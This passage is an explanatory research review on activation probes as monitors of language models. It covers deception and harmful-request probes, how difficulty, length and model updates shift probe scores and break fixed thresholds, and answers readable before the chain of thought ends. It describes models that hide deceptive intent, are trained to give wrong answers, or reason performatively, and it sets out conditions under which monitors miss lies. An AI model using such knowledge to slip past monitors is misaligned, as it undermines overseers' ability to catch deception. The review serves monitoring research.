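# Does overseeing a model's internal states get easier or harder as tasks get harder?

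## What it means to oversee internal states, and what makes a task hard

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states. Overseeing a model's internal states means examining these numbers for properties that may not be apparent from the text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect one property. A probe can serve as a monitor, meaning any system that watches a model and flags some of its outputs or actions. It can be used alone or with a monitor that reads the text.

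One argument for probes is that a model could write something harmless while reasoning internally toward something else, which is the worry behind *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Another is that a probe adds very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having another language model read each request. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs in publicly available versions of Gemini.

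Researchers train truth probes to detect whether a statement is true, and other probes to predict whether the model's own answer is wrong or to detect whether the model is deceiving its reader. A model that repeats a popular misconception is wrong but isn't deceiving anyone. A model that lies may still hold the right answer in its activations, which researchers call latent knowledge. Success at detecting one of these things is therefore weak evidence of success at detecting the others.

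### How a probe reads a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector of d numbers (d is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model), and each layer adds something to that vector and passes it on. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, write the step from layer ℓ to the next as

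h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + Attn(h(ℓ)) + MLP(h(ℓ) + Attn(h(ℓ)))

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP stands for a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a fact added at layer 10 can still be readable at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of steps the model can take before producing a token.

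A linear probe reads the vector h at one layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a plain example. The task is to detect harmful requests, and the labelled examples are 450 prompts from a public test set, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Many come in pairs that share their alarming words: one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its partner asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos runs each prompt through the model, averages the residual-stream vector over the last eight tokens, and rescales each coordinate so that none dominates merely because its values are large. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b that give unsafe prompts high scores and safe prompts low ones, where the score is

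s = w·h + b

that is, each coordinate times its weight, summed, plus the offset. A cruder recipe sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other, and often does about as well.

The vector w is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so activations can change a great deal without affecting the probe. However, even a modest change along w can make the probe useless.

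To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold T and flags every case with s ≥ T. The choice of T depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

### Why a good AUROC does not fix the false alarm rate

Most papers on probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (such as a lie) scores above a randomly chosen negative one (such as an honest answer). Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

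Suppose a probe gives four honest answers the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three lies the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The lie scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is about 0.92. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three lies and raises no false alarms. If every score rises by 0.4, the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores rank. But the false alarm rate depends on how many honest answers score above a fixed threshold, and the old threshold now flags two of the four.

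A probe's false alarm rate can rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would raise the number of false alarms per million benign prompts from about 10,000 to about 151,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18, so someone watching only AUROC would have missed the problem. The study changed the model rather than the difficulty of the task, but anything that shifts a probe's scores can change its false alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

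It is therefore better to report both the AUROC and the share of deceptive responses caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for their deception probe, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold set for 1% false alarms. They measured that 1% on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it may not hold on long or difficult tasks.

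### Senses of "hard"

A question can be hard for people to label, hard for the model to answer, or hard because it involves many steps or a long text. Researchers use "hard" for all of these, and some papers appear to disagree only because they measured different kinds of difficulty.

Tasks can be hard for people in different ways. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) list several reasons a problem can be hard to label: only specialists can solve it, it takes a long time, people feel unsure of their answers, equally expert people disagree, or a reliable method exists but is too expensive, as with a laboratory experiment. They measured difficulty in several ways based on these ideas, such as by school grade, expert rating and required cognitive skill, and found that the measures correlate only weakly with one another.

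Difficulty for a model shows in how often models fail. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took existing results from thousands of language models and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. Fitting both at once keeps a question from looking hard just because weak models attempted it. The estimate doesn't use human judgments of difficulty, and the resulting ranking of questions agrees only weakly with human ratings.

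One of their questions asks for a distinctive feature of high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of depositing thin films. The question's writers rated it postgraduate level, so most people could not tell whether an answer was right, but it was in the easiest tenth of its dataset for the language models. Another question, at third-grade level, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth for the models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong.

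Those models are old, and failures on easy questions have become rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects elementary tasks that at least one recent model had failed, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. On average, they are right on all of sixteen tries, four at each of four close variants of a task, for about 86% of the task families. So how hard a task is for a model increasingly depends on how often the model gets it wrong, which a yes-or-no label from a single attempt can miss.

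Steps and length are convenient for experiments because researchers can vary them while holding much else constant. Jin and colleagues don't settle on one definition of difficulty. They separately vary the depth of reasoning, the number of plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice question, whether the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and the length of the context. They regard these as different kinds of pressure on a model. None of the four directly measures whether a person could check the answer. For example, a person can easily verify a long sum with a calculator, even though it is tedious to work out by hand.

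*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts signals of difficulty by whether they come from people or models and by whether they depend on the task. For example, disagreement among annotators is a human signal that depends on the task, while the improbability of a question's wording under a pre-trained model is a model signal that does not. The difference between human and model difficulty also shows up inside the network. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, for a set of competition mathematics problems, probes on activations from before the model begins its answer could predict human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64.

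Each sense of "hard" creates a different problem for oversight. When people cannot label a case, they cannot train a probe on it or check the probe's output. When the model cannot solve a problem, its activations may contain no correct answer for a truth probe to find. Extra steps or length can change the activations even when people can label the case and the model can solve it.

### Trusted labels are on the easy side

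A probe depends on accurate labels, which people can provide reliably mainly for easy cases. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with doctorates and doctoral students get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. A probe trained on labels of that quality would learn many human errors. But a monitor would be most useful on such problems, because a person can check the model's answers on easy ones.

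In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) build their experiments around this mismatch. They train probes on the easiest quarter of a dataset, where people could verify the answers, and test them on the hardest quarter. However, a model usually answers easy questions correctly, so the true answer and what the model will say are usually the same on the training data, and one can't tell from the labels which of the two a probe has learned.

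To score a probe on hard cases, researchers need the right answers, so they can test it only on cases that someone can solve. Applying the results of any experiment on easy-to-hard generalization (performance on hard cases after training only on easy ones) to problems that nobody can solve is therefore an extrapolation. Mallen and colleagues use stand-ins for difficulty, such as the size of the numbers in a sum, the population of a city, or the average error of a family of smaller language models, and warn against treating their models' scores as a guide to what people find hard. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label, such as unsolved scientific problems.

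### How a monitor can fail on hard cases

A probe may work on easy cases but do poorly on hard ones for several reasons. The activations may lack the relevant information. They may contain it in a different form, so that the old direction w no longer detects it. Or the probe may still rank cases correctly, but its old threshold no longer separates them well. These problems have quite different remedies, so it is worth finding out which one has occurred.

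The test is to train a second probe on labelled hard cases, then compare both probes on hard cases that neither was trained on. The second probe's performance serves as a ceiling because it shows how much a probe of that type can extract when its training data match the test cases.

| What went wrong | AUROC of the easy-trained probe on hard cases | AUROC of the hard-trained probe on hard cases | False alarms at the old threshold |
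|---|---|---|---|
| Information absent | Low | Low | Uninformative |
| Information present in a different form | Low | High | Uninformative |
| Threshold no longer fits | High | High | Off target |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both of the first two outcomes, caused by further training rather than task difficulty. One training objective erased specific facts from the activations of small models. Freshly trained probes also failed, so the facts were gone, although the models predicted text as well as before. In other runs, ordinary continued training reduced the performance of old probes to near chance within 1,500 steps. A simple linear mapping between the old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information had only moved.

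Changing the dataset can have the same effect as that continued training. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal, one of the better designs scored 0.63 on short answers when its training and test data matched, and 0.32 when its training data came from a single dataset for a different task. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset still did well, which suggests that the information is still in the activations but relates to correctness differently in each dataset.

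A probe can still work after a model's encoding changes, though. Tsatsos compared four base models with later versions built from them, and found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. After a rotation by an angle θ, a fixed probe should keep roughly cos θ of the original separation between the classes, or 0.82 at 35°. The probes kept slightly more than this, and their AUROC on the original test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Measuring how far activations have moved is therefore a poor way to tell whether a probe still works.

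Prompt length is closer to difficulty, but the evidence from it is harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which weights some tokens more than others before producing a score, on short prompts only. It missed 87.88% of attacks in very long prompts. The same design missed 1.34% when its training data included long prompts, so the information was certainly present. But these error rates depend on the chosen thresholds, so they don't show whether length changed how the model encodes attacks or just made the threshold unsuitable. The probe trained on short prompts also raised no false alarms on long innocent prompts, as we would expect if length had lowered every score. Dilution is a plausible cause, because a request that fills 1% of a prompt contributes only 1% of a plain average over its tokens. A design that instead uses the highest-scoring stretch of text achieved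 most of the same improvement after training on short prompts alone. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of long innocent prompts.

When only the threshold is wrong, it can be fixed without new labels. Shire and Kim restored the intended false alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts. This works for harmful requests because an operator can keep a stock of prompts known to be benign. A truth probe that flags falsehoods would need a stock of hard statements known to be true, and the shortage of such statements was the original problem. Mallen and colleagues similarly note that when a detector is fitted to truthful answers on easy questions, it may be difficult to choose a threshold that also treats truthful answers on hard questions as normal.

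Comparing a frozen probe, which measures whether an existing monitor still works, with a refitted probe, which measures what some monitor could learn given labels, has its own weaknesses. A low score for the refitted probe shows only that a classifier of that type could not find the information at that layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also points out that when probe scores fall on unfamiliar data, either the model's representation has degraded or the data carry less information about the target. A high score can mislead too, because the refitted probe may have picked up words that happen to go with the label. Tsatsos therefore also trains a classifier on the text alone and measures how far the probe outperforms it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that truth probes refitted for each wording of an instruction had AUROCs as far apart as 0.998 and 0.080 under two wordings that produced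 almost the same rate of deception.

With those cautions, the test can be informative. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. On hard questions, a probe trained with the true answers reached an AUROC of about 0.86 in Bob's contexts and 0.87 in Alice's. The models' activations still contained the right answers when the models wrote wrong ones. If a probe trained on easy questions does worse than this on the hard questions in Bob's contexts, it is failing to find information that exists.

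Oversight may get easier as tasks get harder, mainly because a model can take only so many steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write out long reasoning as text that a monitor can read. But it may also get harder, mainly because trustworthy labels run out just as the activations become less like those the probe was trained on.

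## How activations change as problems get harder

A probe trained on easy problems would need no adjustment if hard problems produced much the same activations. Researchers have studied whether harder problems change how activity is spread across a layer's coordinates or how many layers the model uses, and whether the activations encode difficulty itself. The differences they have found are mostly gradual, and some are very small for any single problem.

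### Sparser activations in the last layer

The broadest claim comes from Jin and colleagues, who find that the last layer's activations become sparser as tasks get harder. A vector is sparse in this sense when a few of its coordinates hold most of its size. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the k% of coordinates with the largest absolute values:

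S_k(h) = (sum of h_i² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h_i² over all coordinates)

If a vector has ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, the squares add up to 18. The largest coordinate contributes 9, so the Top-10% Energy, the share from the largest tenth of the coordinates, is 50%. If all ten coordinates were equal, it would be 10%. The measure does not depend on the vector's length, so doubling every coordinate leaves it unchanged. Jin and colleagues compute it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. They mostly ask for answers without written reasoning, because written reasoning made the pattern less stable.

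Harder versions of a task gave sparser last-layer vectors on average for all four kinds of difficulty tested: deeper reasoning, more wrong options, conflicting text and longer context. The tests with more wrong options added five or ten to questions that already had ten, and the longer-context tests put the same question after 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background. Conflicting text, such as a definition that says an equation equates nine expressions, raised Top-10% Energy by about five percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B.

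In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity across the five levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is above 0.89 in absolute value on each of three measures. The trend is in the same direction on 10,000 problems from a larger collection, DeepMATH-103K, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷.

Neither result means that sparsity is a good guide to the difficulty of a single problem. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would give a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁷, yet difficulty would account for only about 5% of the variation in sparsity. For two smaller models, Jin and colleagues report the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy across individual DeepMATH problems as 0.13 (Qwen2.5-3B) and 0.27 (Qwen2.5-1.5B).

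Averaging can explain most of the gap between these figures and 0.89. If the correlation for single problems is r, and the relation is roughly linear, then averages over groups of n equally difficult problems correlate with difficulty at about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

With r = 0.27 and n = 100, the average size of a MATH-500 level, the correlation between difficulty and a group's average sparsity comes to 0.94, because averaging mostly cancels out variation unrelated to difficulty. An operator might therefore use sparsity to notice that a whole batch of questions has become harder, but not to decide whether one question is hard. Jin and colleagues tried one application, using sparsity to pick worked examples that matched a question's difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% using an existing method of choosing examples, a small gain of seven problems.

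### Why harder inputs might be sparser

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and rules generate new facts from old ones: if x has relation r1 to y, and y has relation r2 to z, then x has relation r3 to z. They tested the models on facts from the training data, on new facts that follow in three or more steps, and on new facts that follow in one or two. The last group was hardest, because short rules apply so widely that a query often has several valid answers. Difficulty in this experiment therefore comes from unfamiliarity and ambiguity rather than from the number of steps.

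Only the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed the pattern consistently. After 2,500 training steps, its accuracy on the three tests was 81%, 63% and 38%, and its Top-10% Energy was 45.7%, 45.9% and 46.2%, a rise of only about half a percentage point.

Their explanation is that models develop denser representations of familiar inputs. Early in training, Top-5% Energy on training examples rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32%, which they interpret as the model picking out a few useful features. It then fell to about 28% while accuracy held steady. They think the model was then spreading what it had learned over more coordinates, and that representations of rarely seen inputs stay sparse because they don't go through this phase.

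This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, Top-10% Energy fell by 0.77 points on the familiar facts and 0.82 points on the hardest ones, so the hard facts did not lag behind the familiar ones. Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that sparsity can rise and then fall. In the proof, the early rise comes from weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a model's weights, but they trained the toy model without weight decay.

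Another of their results suggests that sparsity responds to odd input at least as much as to hard questions. They put different texts before simple questions, such as what colour a mango is on the inside. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Top-5% Energy averaged 57% after a true sentence on a related subject, 60% after a false one, and 76% after a single random word. The random word made the prompt shorter and stranger, but it hardly made the question more difficult.

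The change also appears mainly in the last layer. As the background text grew longer, sparsity in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly constant while the final layers diverged. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the relation between sparsity and difficulty was slightly reversed (correlation −0.09). The next-token probabilities are computed directly from the last-layer vector, so sparsity there may partly reflect which word comes next or how uncertain the prediction is. Many probes read middle layers, so the sparsity finding gives little reason to expect them to fail. Even in the last layer, energy can move between coordinates without changing the vector's component along a probe's direction w.

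### The path through a written solution

Top-k Energy describes a single vector. The pattern looks almost like the opposite for the path that activations trace over a whole written solution. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports that this path spreads over more dimensions on the hardest MATH-500 problems than on the easiest. At a layer three quarters of the way up, the number of dimensions separated level 1 from level 5 problems with an AUROC of 0.90 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.96 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model succeeded in 48% of its attempts at the hard problems, so the signal doesn't merely mark problems the model can't solve.

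These findings are consistent, since each vector can be concentrated in a few coordinates while the path as a whole covers many. But harder problems also tend to get longer solutions, and a longer path has more opportunity to spread out. Using only the first fifth of the path gave nearly the same AUROCs, but this only partly addresses the effect of length, because the first fifth of a longer solution is also longer.

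*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) shows that correcting for length can change the correlation between difficulty and how directly the path runs. On programming problems, the raw correlation was negative across models, but after the correction, models trained to reason at length differed from otherwise matched models. On logic puzzles, the corrected correlations were modest and nearly the same for both groups, with medians of +0.26 and +0.24. Difficulty does seem to affect the path beyond its length, but the size of the effect depends on the task and the model.

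### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model has the same number of layers for every problem, but it could make little use of some of them on easy ones. A probe at a fixed layer might then read a finished result on an easy problem and a half-finished one on a hard problem. A model's effective depth is the share of its layers whose computation affects the output, and researchers disagree about whether it grows with difficulty.

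One way to measure it is to leave layers out. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, run a model on a problem, then repeat the run while skipping one layer for all tokens up to some point in the answer. They record how much the computation on later tokens changes, which gives layer l an importance e_l. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

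d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

If layers 10, 20 and 30 had importances of 2, 1 and 1, and no other layer mattered, the score would be 17.5. The score would rise if the model relied more on late layers for harder problems. It did not rise with difficulty across the five levels of the MATH dataset, or with the number of facts a question chained together. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half of the network barely affected later tokens, which suggests that those layers mostly adjust the probabilities of the current token.

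These averages use only 20 examples per level, so they could miss a shift of a few layers. The flat score also isn't inherent to transformers, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model stops working out its answer and starts refining it. They defined this layer in three ways:

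- The layers' outputs switch from cancelling what is already in the residual stream to reinforcing it.
- The model's provisional prediction comes within half its maximum distance of the final prediction.
- The five likeliest words in the provisional prediction begin to overlap substantially with the final five.

The provisional predictions come from the logit lens, which takes an earlier layer's vector, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step for converting a vector into word probabilities.

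Hu and colleagues compared twelve models from the Qwen-2.5 family on everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics, and found no consistent increase in the depth used on harder tasks. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the switch from cancelling to reinforcing came at layer 43 for sentence completion, 46 for grade-school problems and 43 for competition problems. The 14-billion-parameter models, however, switched three to five layers later on mathematics than on sentence completion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and for one small model the distance measure gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks. Models with further training on long written reasoning used no more of their depth than the others, which suggests that their better results come from writing more.

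Both studies average over many tokens of an answer, much of which is routine wording. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoid this by asking for a one-word answer. A short story gives a chain of family relations, and the model must name the relation between the people at its two ends. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". There are 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten links.

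Here some models did need more layers for harder problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a reasoning version of Phi-4, the accuracy of the logit lens began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. On ten-link stories, the logit lens was right up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers of the Phi-4 model, while the model's final output was right about 10% of the time and was often just a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format may partly explain this.

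They also traced how information moves between words. They changed one relation in a story, for example from brother to father, and ran both versions. Then they copied one vector from the original run into the altered run, at a single token and layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. If copying the vector at the altered word restores the answer at layer 5 but not at layer 15, later words have already picked up the information by layer 15. In longer stories, later words generally picked it up at earlier layers, so the models used more of their depth to combine information across words.

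The result depends on training. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. When they updated every weight, correct answers to harder stories emerged at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they made only restricted updates to the attention weights, the answers emerged at about the same layer for all chain lengths, although the models still used more layers to mix information in longer stories. The fully updated models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which were longer than any in training. The models with restricted updates kept their language ability and handled the longer chains.

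Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. That explanation is reasonable, but their own test also has a weakness, because every extra link adds a sentence and so difficulty and text length rise together.

There is also evidence that extra depth would help models. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model skips some layers or repeats others, in a sequence that can vary by input. For most models, a larger share of the solvable problems needed such a modified sequence on harder datasets. So the modest change in depth on hard problems doesn't mean that the standard number of layers is enough for them.

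Ordinary pretrained models use nearly the same depth on easy and hard problems. This is convenient for oversight because a probe at layer 20 reads roughly the same stage of processing on both, give or take a few layers. Heavy training on a narrow task could change this, and it would then be worth checking several layers before relying on one.

### Reading difficulty from the activations

Although the overall form of the activations changes little, a linear probe can predict a problem's difficulty from them quite well. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on 60 models, using activations from just before the model begins its answer. For competition mathematics, with difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each problem, the rank correlation between predicted and rated difficulty ranged from 0.82 for the worst model to 0.88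 for the best. For grade-school mathematics, with ratings based on how often language models succeed, the highest correlation was only 0.58.

That comparison varies both the problems and the source of the difficulty ratings, so it can't separate their effects. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, both kinds of rating cover the same problems, and the probes still predict the human ratings better, so the source does matter. Those probes also beat predictions based on word frequencies or question length.

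Lugoloobi and Russell's best difficulty probes mostly use activations from middle layers, where sparsity hardly changes. So activations in these layers differ systematically between easy and hard problems in a way that overall sparsity doesn't capture.

Much of this signal is common to different languages. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 competition problems from English into 20 other languages, trained a probe on each language and tested it on all the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation was 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages. Probes worked best within a language at around layer 30 of 32, and across languages at around layer 16. Using the late layer across languages lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the middle layer within a language lowered it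 by only 0.01. Choosing the layer with the best score on familiar data can therefore produce a probe that transfers poorly.

The probes worked across languages, so they probably hadn't just memorised difficult English words. But a probe could still use numbers, formulas and relative length, which translation largely preserves. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in a difficulty probe's output. Difficulty was readable at every layer, but reading it required many directions in the activations, so a single line from easy to hard may be too simple a description.

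It is also unclear whether models use the information that probes detect. Lugoloobi and Russell added multiples of the difficulty direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it solved problems. Pushing toward "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate, while pushing toward "hard" mostly did the reverse. Some of the improvement came from stopping the model from repeating a word until it ran out of space, which may have little to do with difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports a similar test, in which pushing the activations at layer 15 of a Qwen model by two standard deviations changed the probe's readings at later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning.

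Further training can also change how well difficulty can be predicted from a model's activations. Lugoloobi and Russell trained new probes at each stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their performance in early and middle layers. This may be because the model-derived ratings came from other, older models, and became less representative of what this model found difficult as it improved.

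### When a probe reads the format instead

A probe can be highly accurate without detecting the property it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. However, each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe could have scored 100% by recognising only the dataset. The datasets differed in style and subject matter, and one offered two answer options while the others offered four.

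Sahoo and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the probes had detected only task format.

Each dataset had exactly one type of reasoning, so removing everything that identifies the dataset also removes everything that identifies the type. The probes' accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the types differently, and Sahoo and colleagues concede that their method may discard a real signal. They also tried to push the model from one type of reasoning to another along the direction between them. This worked no better than pushing in random directions, but they tested it on at most 15 problems. So neither the probes' perfect score nor the control is evidence about whether the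 model represents types of reasoning.

The same problem arises when easy cases come from one dataset and hard cases from another. A difficulty probe may then detect differences in style instead of difficulty, and a truth probe may fail on the hard set because the style changed. The depth comparison by Hu and colleagues has this weakness, since sentence completion and competition mathematics differ in much more than difficulty. Comparing difficulty levels within one dataset avoids most of this problem. Adding wrong options to an unchanged question, as Jin and colleagues did, is better still, although it lengthens the prompt.

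### How a small shift upsets a fixed threshold

In these studies, the sparsity of activations and the difficulty that can be read from them both change smoothly as problems get harder, and pretrained models process hard problems at roughly the same layers as easy ones. None found a level of difficulty at which a model switches to an entirely different way of representing problems. But most of the studies used fairly small open models and mathematics problems with known answers, so a sharper change could still occur in stronger models or on unsolved problems.

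A difference of degree is enough to make a monitor with a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose that a lie detector's scores on easy questions are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for honest answers and 3 for lies. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest answers and catches 75% of lies.

Now let every score on hard questions be higher by 1. Honest answers follow N(1,1), and the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their average. The false alarm rate is now 9.2%, or 92 false alarms per 1,000 honest answers instead of 10. But the AUROC on hard questions is exactly what it was on easy ones, because it depends only on the gap between the average lie and the average honest answer:

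AUROC = Φ(gap / √2) = Φ(3 / √2) ≈ 0.98

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Other changes to the scores on hard questions have quite different effects:

| Scores on hard questions | False alarms | Lies caught | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on easy questions | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores 1 higher | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
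| Scores for lies 2 lower, honest scores unchanged | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |

A uniform fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise. An operator would quickly notice a ninefold increase in false alarms after a rise, but after a fall might welcome having almost none, without realizing that the detector was missing almost two thirds of the lies. Pooling easy and hard questions doesn't reveal the shift either. If half the questions in a test set are easy and half are hard, and all scores on the hard ones are 1 higher, the pooled AUROC is still 0.97.

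Whether real probes suffer such shifts depends on how their direction relates to difficulty. For a linear probe with direction w, the average score for honest answers changes by

w·(m_hard − m_easy)

where m_hard and m_easy are the average activations for honest answers to hard and easy questions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in size, so a difficulty signal unrelated to w would hardly move the score. But w comes from training data. If the false statements in that data also tend to concern harder subjects, the probe will learn some of the difficulty signal along with the truth. The success of difficulty probes shows that m_hard and m_easy differ, but not how much of the difference lies along the direction of a truth or deception probe. An operator can estimate that without knowing any right answers, by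 comparing the probe's average scores on easy and hard questions, provided that lies are rare in both.

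## When the final answer becomes readable inside the model

A probe can detect a model's answer only after the model has computed one. Models that reason at length write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer. The answer might be readable in the activations from the first word of that text, or only near its end. If it is readable early, an activation monitor can detect it long before someone reading the text could. If it becomes readable only near the end, the monitor adds little to what the text already shows.

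### Three ways to read an unfinished chain of thought

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, correct or not. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of an exam covering 57 subjects, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

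One prediction comes from an attention probe, which reads the activations of all the tokens so far at one layer. In its simplest form, such a probe gives token t the weight

a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (sum of e^(q·h_s) over all tokens s so far)

where h_t is the token's activation and q is a vector learned in training. It then adds up the weighted activations and applies a linear classifier with one output per option. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on MMLU-Redux, cutting the chains at random points so that the probe would work at any length.

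Another prediction is a forced answer, for which the researchers insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, add the beginning of an answer, and record the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The last prediction comes from a text monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads the question and the partial reasoning. It is instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" until the text leans toward an option.

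On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor caught up only later. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call it performative reasoning when a model keeps writing out its reasoning after its answer is readable from the activations. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions started much less accurate and improved at more similar rates.

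To measure the difference, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning, then average the gap between the two curves' slopes. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.8 to 1 while the monitor's rises from 0.3 to 1. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.5. If both rose from 0.3 to 1, the gap would be zero.

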